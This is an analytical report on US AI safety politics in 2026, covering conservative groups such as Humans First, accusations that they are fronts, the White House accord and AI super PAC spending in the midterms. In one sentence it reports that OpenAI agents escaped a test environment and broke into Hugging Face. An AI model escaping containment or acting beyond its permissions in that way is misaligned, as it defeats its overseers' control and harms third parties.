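The surveys and Open Philanthropy's long search for right-of-centre projects are good evidence that the AI safety community has a shortage of Republican specialists. The evidence for a shortage in Congress is much weaker. Leicht's remark that the party had no AI safety senators was one observer's judgement, and Hawley's bill already made it look doubtful. There seems to be no published count of Republican or Democratic aides who understand frontier AI. Greene's vote shows that an office can miss an important clause,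 but an aide could have found it without technical training.

Fiefia's bill failed after a Republican White House opposed it, even though he had worked in the technology industry, his party controlled the legislature and his colleagues on the committee had raised no objection. This suggests that a lack of expertise is sometimes not the main obstacle. He plans to introduce the bill again in 2027.

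## AI safety groups built for the political right

The White House stopped Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, apparently without much fear of how its own voters would react. A few groups run by conservatives hope to change that by organising Trump supporters who want limits on AI. The best known, Humans First, began inside the AI safety community, which made it easy for opponents to attack.

### The organisations and their leaders

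Brendan Steinhauser has run the Alliance for Secure AI since at least 2025. He earlier helped build the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, managed John Cornyn's Senate campaign and helped elect Ted Cruz. His wife, Randan Steinhauser, leads the group's coalition of faith leaders and once worked under Betsy DeVos, Trump's first education secretary. Shortly before the midterms, the couple described the Alliance's lobbying, media campaigns and volunteer organising to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira doubted that small bills and protests against data centres would bring results quickly enough. The Steinhausers argued that this work builds the coalition they will need to get rules on superintelligence.

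Janet Kelly leads the Alliance for a Better Future, another conservative group, which also wrote a memo on the 2026 elections.

Some cross-party organisations also look for conservative allies. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for AI regulation for years, gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans. Attendees did not know who else was coming until they arrived, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which retells a report by The Verge. The institute excluded the AI industry. The meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

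Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. The newspaper added that these new allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, claimed that the effective altruism movement had retained half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover" while the staff, donors and agenda stayed overwhelmingly Democratic. A bipartisan group with a Democratic leader, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation under the former congressman Brad Carson, is especially open to this charge. Hiring a Republican lobbyist can get an organisation into Republican offices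 without changing its goals. But a Republican may also take such a job because they think AI is dangerous, and counting hires isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### How Humans First became a conservative group

Humans First began as an attempt to organise both parties. Joe Allen, then on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, discussed the idea in the summer of 2025 with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit unconnected to the government's testing centre. Allen never believed that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the researchers' warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement. In January 2026 two of the nonprofit's staff, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The nonprofit also lent the group start-up money.

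The group had a left coalition and a right coalition. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, ran the left coalition. Amy Kremer ran the right coalition, after Steinhauser recommended her. Kremer had organised some of the first Tea Party protests and founded several pro-Trump groups. She also helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her ability to bring large numbers of ordinary people to a protest.

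Even in this cross-party phase, Humans First sent different people to different audiences. In Florida in early March, Kremer led supporters to the state House speaker's office to demand a vote on Governor DeSantis's AI bill. Later that month, a Spitfire News reporter attended a town hall in a Manhattan church, where the audience seemed to lean liberal. All three speakers came from left-wing organising, and Allen sat in the back corner and didn't speak.

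During the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, shared an essay attacking the group. His post had more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, and Elon Musk called the essay troubling. A month later, Humans First announced that Kremer would become its chair, that it would work only with conservatives, and that its progressive staff would form their own organisation. They were still setting it up in August, and McCoy had left by then.

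Kremer's group then took on six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns. Its Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed a document certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020, though he had lost the state. One adviser, Sarah Makin, had worked in the White House during Trump's first term.

On 18 May Humans First published an open letter asking Trump to require government tests of the most powerful AI models before their release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon, Steinhauser, Geoffrey Miller, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, and dozens of pastors and regional activists among the more than 60 signatories. The letter compared the tests to existing controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft. "America First means American strength, American security, and the protection of our people first,"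 it said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

Three days later, on 21 May, Trump dropped plans to sign an order that would have called only for voluntary controls, according to *MAGA Divided Over AI As Trump Pushes For Rapid Expansion*, an Agence France-Presse report published by NDTV. The order he signed in June also made testing voluntary, so the letter's signatories did not get what they asked for. The May reversal suggests that the president's allies in Silicon Valley had more influence than the signatories.

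Humans First next campaigned against data centres, which have angered many people in rural areas that vote heavily for Trump. In June it announced rallies in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). On 18 July opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, and Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) credits Humans First with coordinating them.

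Many of the protests were probably small. Transformer's reporter saw more than 30 people in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. A sceptical observer writing for the Lexington Institute counted 12 to 15 in Charles Town, West Virginia (*On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*). If those two protests were typical, about 2,000 to 4,000 people took part nationwide. Local groups had signed themselves up, and the protesters in Kenilworth knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

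### One group for each party?

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the cross-party version was a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work". She said the left and the right use different words and organise differently. She also argued that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that Trump supporters would not trust a group whose other half had campaigned for Harris.

Polls suggest that a conservative AI safety group has an audience. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Transformer, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But Republican politicians mostly follow a president who distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. Anton Leicht's case for separate organisations, which would argue with each other about everything except the safety rules, also supports having a conservative group.

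Allen disagreed and left because of the split. He told Transformer that he was willing to pursue nonpartisanship even if it was "a pipe dream". A group with members from both parties is evidence that the parties can agree, which is useful when a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. A conservative group has to rely on joint letters and events for that evidence.

The split also made some local alliances harder. Before the Kenilworth protest, progressives who wanted to attend wrote to its organiser, Renee Spaziani, with concerns about Humans First's conservative ties. Spaziani, who supports neither side, learned about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist on the day of the protest. Kremer's record also displeased some on the right. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille.

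Two separate groups can also come to disagree on policy. In October 2026, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Many Democrats could support limits on chip exports, but a progressive sister group would have trouble endorsing new visa limits.

The best argument for the split is that Trump might listen to a group of his own supporters. So far he hasn't given Humans First what it wants, and the change of label intensified conservative criticism of the group. But the cross-party version was public for only a few weeks, far too short a time to show that it would have done better.

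### Is Humans First a front?

Sacks shared *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel argued that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them and had built a fake grassroots movement to promote their proposals. He accepted that Bannon and Beck might be sincere, but thought the organisers had "harvested" their views. He expected any safety standards to become a way to control what AI systems are allowed to output.

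Other conservative outlets added to the charge. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* reported that the group used Action Network, an online organising platform that serves progressive causes. Parker Thayer, of the conservative Capital Research Center, had found the platform named in the website's privacy policy. In July, Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relayed a Fox News Digital review that found Green Party members among the protest organisers.

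The Stanford Review made a broader accusation after September. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Review claimed that effective altruists used the incident to carry out a planned campaign for a slowdown, and it traced the donors, former jobs, friendships and forum accounts that connected the people involved. It hardly discussed conservative groups, but like Schachtel it treated shared donors and contacts as evidence of a common plan.

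Some of these claims are easy to check:

| Claim | Made by | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First | The Dossier | True, and organisers confirmed the center's role when reporters asked in March |
| The center received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's grantmaker | The Dossier | True: four grants add up to $12,485,288 |
| Those donors in effect pay Humans First's staff to deliver their message | The Dossier | Unproven |
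| The turn to conservatives only caused no internal backlash | The Dossier | False: Allen left because of it |
| The group gave up its "America First" label and called itself nonpartisan | Berrien | Backwards: the nonpartisan label came first |
| Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists are behind the group | Townhall | Overstated: they organised some local protests |
| Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute | The Stanford Review | Incomplete at best: Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre are also co-founders |

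The grant dates weaken the case that Moskovitz is in control. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records $5.16 million in November 2022 and lists three other grants to the center. The last was an exit grant of $1,866,559 in October 2023, meant to cover about one year of operations. That money should have run out more than a year before Humans First existed. This fits Kremer's statement that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and that her group had taken none of his money. The old grants may still have helped the center build the reserves that funded the loan.

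The center is more likely than Moskovitz to influence Humans First. It created the group, and Jason Hausenloy, who leads the center's policy work, said in a personal capacity that Humans First fits the center's mission. By August the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was. The debt gives the group a reason to keep its founders happy. Most of these details come from Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, but incorporation records that Fox News Digital reviewed support its account of who set up the group.

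Humans First's positions are evidence against outside control. In March it asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Its campaign against data centres and its call for visa restrictions don't look like a Bay Area donor's priorities either. Its demand for testing before release matches what many AI safety groups want, but Bannon and Hawley also want testing.

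Those accused have denied it. Allen told NBC News that he had worked on the subject for years and that nobody could tell him what to say. The center wrote on X that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. Kremer said she hadn't heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier, and that some of her team probably still hadn't.

Some watchdogs don't consider a group a front just because it takes a liberal donor's money. Mike Watson, research director at the Capital Research Center, wrote in 2021 that there was "nothing inherently wrong" with conservative groups doing so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. He was warier of conservatives who moved left after taking the money. Humans First has moved right since its founders lent it money.

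The critics have their own interests. Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, and Townhall's article quotes Tylor Budowich, the founder of the Innovation Council, calling Humans First a "front-group". The council campaigns for Trump's AI Action Plan. Schachtel's main facts were still right. His strongest complaint is that the Humans First website left out the group's founders. The biodefense commission named Open Philanthropy in its announcements, and Humans First could have avoided much of the trouble by being as open about the center.

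The Stanford Review's evidence of a plan is weaker. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September, and the Review notes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. This shows that Coxon had arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. The Review also includes the FRONTIER Act in its account of the reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft in early June.

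### The campaign against effective altruism in September 2026

Sacks had been blaming effective altruists for public hostility to AI since at least November 2025, when Fortune covered the dispute (Roytburg, 2025). One defender of the movement dismissed the comparison to a cult, suggesting that effective altruism saved 50,000 lives a year.

Trump also dismissed concerns about AI risk after the resignation of Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He went on to call AI risk a "HOAX" spread by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*.

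Amodei had proposed that companies give outside evaluators from METR the same kind of access as employees. On 16 September the New York Post called METR a group of "super-woke globalists" on its front page. Townhall described the connections behind the attack. METR grew out of a project at the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who led the center, was a friend of Amodei's, had worked with him, and had held an early position on a trust connected to Anthropic. Some of METR's leaders have professional or family ties to Christiano. METR denied that these ties made it less willing to challenge Anthropic.

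Those ties to Anthropic matter because METR would be judging the company, but they have nothing to do with being woke. Republican evaluators with the same friendships would have the same conflict of interest.

That week Bannon and Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The American Conservative saw the event as a sign that the two parties might still deal with AI together, but feared they would divide over it. It expected that by 2028 Republicans would probably want as much AI as possible and Democrats would oppose it. It called the next year and a half decisive for conservatives. It also argued that the White House and its allies had settled on effective altruism as an internal enemy, and that this choice was much less spontaneous than the growth of the movement they were attacking.

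On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists four voluntary commitments:

- use internal controls to monitor models during training and after release
- set up an internal team to oversee those controls
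- have an outside party assess the company's safety practices
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive both sets of findings

The center thought these commitments went little further than what the leading companies had already promised. It saw more potential in a clause under which the companies will meet regularly to agree on safety standards, because Amodei had worried that antitrust law might forbid such talks. The accord also says that turning the commitments into law may make sense over time.

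Trump's tone towards Amodei also changed. He had invited Amodei to a private dinner, and at the White House he called him "fantastic". The blogger thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, attributed the agreement partly to Trump being able to accept safety measures under a different name. Thezvi expected relations between Trump and Amodei to flip at least five more times within a year.

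If thezvi is right, the September attacks targeted the people and vocabulary of AI safety more than outside checks on AI companies. If so, conservative groups can ask for the same checks in words the president likes. But a voluntary accord puts little burden on the companies, and Trump's signature on it doesn't show that he would accept the mandatory tests Humans First asked for in May.

### Recruiting conservatives after September

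Nobody seems to have counted how many conservatives joined or left the field after the attacks. The few accounts from named people suggest the attacks did not stop people from volunteering. Steinhauser told Shapira that his group's biggest problem was capacity, because so many people were offering to help. He didn't say how many were conservatives, and the head of an advocacy group has an incentive to describe his movement as growing.

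Shapira, who has voted for both parties, had recently announced that he was a Republican. He did so then because Democrats in Congress seemed to be using AI safety against Trump, and he wanted to show that a Republican could support it. Steinhauser agreed that the movement had to stay out of that fight and cited DeSantis and Hawley as proof that it could. He thought Republicans were coming to support AI safety more slowly than Democrats, who had seen the political benefits sooner.

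Nate Soares, co-author of a bestselling book on AI and extinction, had arranged to see one representative in September and ended up taking questions from about six members, according to a report quoted by thezvi. Thezvi writes that the new interest came especially, though not only, from Democrats. If Democratic offices ask for advice sooner, the field will build more contacts with Democrats even if it treats both parties alike.

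The attacks probably did the most harm to conservatives who want government jobs. Public ties to AI safety were already a handicap with Trump's personnel office, and the president has now called the subject a hoax. A Republican engineer might reasonably keep quiet about AI safety until 2029. Kremer doesn't have that problem, because she isn't applying for a job and her loyalty to Trump is hard to question.

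Most of the conservatives these groups have hired are organisers and campaigners like her. Humans First plans to train more grassroots organisers, who can bring people to a protest or pressure a senator's office. A Republican committee that wants someone to draft a testing rule will still have to look elsewhere.

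## AI money and party lines in the 2026 midterm elections

Conservative groups such as Humans First pressured Republican officials, but far more money went into influencing who would hold those offices. By the highest estimates, two networks of super PACs, one favoring light regulation of AI and the other stricter safeguards, spent more than $100 million on the 2026 elections. Both tried to avoid aligning with either party.

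### One arm for each party

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from technology investors. Its lead committee funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. By late February 2026 it had given each $10 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a crypto industry network that backs friendly candidates in both parties, usually with ads that never mention crypto, as Citation Needed's *Networks* explains. Separate arms let a network spend in a Republican primary without asking voters to trust a group that openly supports Democrats.

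The network's donors were less evenly split between the parties. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $80.8 million in contributions from election filings, of which $75 million came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave a total of $116 million to political causes in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans. The network's only named Democratic funder, the investor Ron Conway, gave $500,000 and announced in October that he would not give again.

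Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, runs the Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Stewart also chairs the America First Policy Institute's AI team, which connects him to Trump's side of the party.

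Less is known about Public First's donors because its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to name them. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February on condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition has limited effect, since a gift for public education lets a group use more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

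Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, told WYSU (2026) that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That is a fair description of the donors, and it helps explain why the two networks did not divide neatly along party lines.

### Where the money went

The filings list what each network spent to support or oppose candidates for Congress. The figures cover Public First's spending up to late October and Leading the Future's up to late November.

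| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | none |
| Opposing Republicans | none | $0.8 million |

Public First spent more on Democrats than on Republicans because of one race. It spent $13.2 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. In all other races, it spent about $2.4 million on Democrats and $6.5 million on Republicans. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, which was all of its negative spending. Its largest spending on a Republican was $5.2 million for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

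NDTV Profit reports higher totals of $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. It also puts Public First's spending on Bores at $15 million. The higher totals probably include money that these filings omit. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida, and that Public First gave $3 million to another committee supporting Scott Wiener in California.

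In Florida's 25th District, each network backed the party usually associated with the other. Public First spent about $860,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and another $740,000 against one of his rivals. Leading the Future spent more than $300,000 in the primaries supporting the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November.

In July, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That is more than twice what the network spent on ads for Republican candidates. A Republican politician who knew only about the Bores race could still reasonably have thought Public First was a Democratic group.

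### What the win rates show

By NDTV Profit's count two days after the election, 10 of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress and 41 of Leading the Future's 48 had won. Two races were still open, including the one for the Mississippi Senate seat of Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith, whom Leading the Future had backed. Democrats won that seat, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so Leading the Future's final total is 41 or 42, depending on the other race.

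No published count seems to divide all the winners and losers by party. The results that news reports name do point in one direction:

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Wiener, Manny Rutinel and Valerie Foushee won; Bores lost | Singer and several others lost |
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz and Ben McAdams won | Graham, Hyde-Smith, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |

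At least four of Leading the Future's six or seven losing candidates were therefore Republicans. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Republicans were losing close races all over the country, so these losses reflect a bad year for the party more than the effect of AI money.

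Leading the Future's high win rate is no better a measure of influence. The group spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning, and eight who each have a 40% chance, should expect about 42 winners even if its money doesn't change a single vote. To find the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare the candidates the group backed with similar ones who received none.

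Primaries are a better place to look for influence, since they often decide who holds a safe seat, and both networks spent most of their money there. But the result of the most expensive primary is hard to interpret. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite from the start and also campaigned on AI safety. The attack ads may have hurt Bores, or he might have lost even without them.

The fight seems to have done Leading the Future some harm. After pushback from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in a Politico article that politicians no longer seemed afraid of the network (excerpted in Encode's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). Calvin is on the other side of the dispute, but Brockman's decision supports his view, since donors don't usually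 pull back from a group that is succeeding.

The 41 winners will not necessarily all vote against AI regulation. McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails, and Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. The network may still get meetings with the people it helped, which is useful because it mainly wants to weaken or stop bills. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) points out that the networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI, so the wins don't show what voters who saw the ads think about it.

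### What the election did to the partisan label

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good to society, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Gage.

The 56% figure is hard to interpret because the question combined AI and data centres, and someone angry about electricity bills may not have been thinking about a model escaping human control. Wiblin, whose podcast belongs to the careers group 80,000 Hours, wants Congress to act on AI risk and has good reason to emphasise the issue, but he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against Republicans.

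The gap between Republicans and Democrats in polls on AI depends on the question. Republicans were about as worried as Democrats in the survey by Pew, a nonpartisan research centre. In the Annenberg survey, run by a university centre, they were much less likely than Democrats to say the government had regulated too little. Wiblin cites a poll, without naming its sponsor, in which almost 80% of Republicans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

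Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more AI regulation. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty argued that voters had not known whom to trust on AI at the start of the cycle and that Democrats now had the lead, according to Riccardi in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Riccardi quotes no poll figures for that lead. The group is increasing its spending on the issue, with $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI.

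Some Republicans drew a similar lesson. In its election memo, the Alliance for a Better Future told Republicans to change course on AI. The group already wanted limits on AI, so its advice is weaker evidence than the same opinion from people who work for the industry. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who co-chairs a large firm's technology practice, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message on AI had turned voters off and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

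AE Studio had used competition with China to interest Republican lawmakers in safety research. The argument may still work in a meeting with a senator on a defence committee, but Joynes's remark suggests that the senator would find it of little use with voters at home.

The election therefore made AI safety more popular and probably more partisan. Republicans now have more to gain in elections by supporting safeguards, so Democrats have a reason to hope they don't. Some Republicans, notably Ron DeSantis, have broken with Trump on AI. If more do so before 2028, Democrats will lose an advantage that their strategists are spending money to keep.

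### Is the safety money too concentrated?

Anton Leicht worried about this well before the vote. He expected employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when the companies went public, and many of them to spend the money on politics. He thought that only a handful of organisations could use that much money, and that most of them shared a strategy of waiting for a better federal bill.

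He worries partly that a single strategy can fail, but he also thinks concentrated money creates its own opposition. If a few organisations represent AI safety, opponents have an easy target for attack ads and fundraising. Each network then has to fight wherever the other spends, and candidates learn to avoid the subject. He believes an opponent can cancel out a large effort with a much smaller one. The Bores race fits that claim, since Leading the Future spent a little over half as much as Public First, but Lasher's early lead makes it an uncertain example.

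Established groups would dislike some of the separate organisations that Leicht wants. Future donors could help by committing money now to the kinds of candidates they would support, which would give experienced operatives time to build these organisations. Donors would have to give up control, because good operatives will not take tactical orders from funders. Some of the new groups would also publicly attack the established ones.

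No one seems to have published a direct reply, but Leicht himself sets out the case for concentrating donations. On that argument, Democrats will drive technology regulation and can't win a majority against unions and child-safety groups, so donors should back the strategy those allies accept. Leicht answers that money loses its power in heavily contested races, and that donors do more good by giving politicians of every kind a position on AI they can defend.

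Carson's public statements suggest another answer. He said in June that every dollar Public First raised showed officials they would not "stand alone" if they backed safeguards. Keeping that promise would take a group large enough to match Leading the Future in a hard race, and ten small groups might not manage that. Leading the Future lost donors after the Bores race, which is some evidence for this view even though Bores lost.

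More groups entered the field during 2026, though mostly on one side. Gage classes two of the newer ones, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, as "AI populists". All 11 candidates they targeted lost, but Tomorrow Together was running ads against Republicans in a Democratic landslide. Guardrails Alliance also targeted Democrats, and helped unseat Jimmy Gomez in California. Neither group is the kind Leicht had in mind for reaching a free-market Republican. Public First's conservative project is closer, but it belongs to the same network that spent $13 million on Bores.

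### Advocates and a Democratic Congress

Advocates will find it much easier to get the majority to listen in 2027. Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, will be in the House. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), which advises companies, the law firm WilmerHale expects committees to ask how developers test models before release and whether staff changes have weakened the federal testing centre. AI safety researchers can help write those questions. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, so some of the same people may be drafting state bills.

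Congress has not settled who will lead its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A panel with members from both parties would give advocates one place to build relationships with Republicans. If the work stays with a dozen committees, advocates will have to build those relationships separately on each committee, with minority staffs that have just shrunk.

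AI safety advocates' easy access to the Biden administration helped give their field its reputation as a Democratic cause. Work with Congress could reinforce that reputation in 2027, when Democrats will use AI hearings partly to investigate Trump's dealings with the industry. An expert who testifies about the testing centre's lost staff will give Congress useful facts that Democrats can also use in the 2028 campaign.

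This is a problem because a bill still needs four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means winning over 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, has an interest in making regulation sound difficult, but he correctly cited the 60-vote rule after the election when he argued that anyone serious about regulation needed a broad coalition.

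Wiblin suggests starting with measures that Republicans already like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft and tightening controls on chip exports. He thinks some of these could get 70 or more votes in the Senate. Whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports might follow, though he is less sure how much support they have. These bills would leave out most of what AI safety groups want, including any power to stop a dangerous release, but Republicans could vote for them without appearing to join a Democratic campaign against the president.
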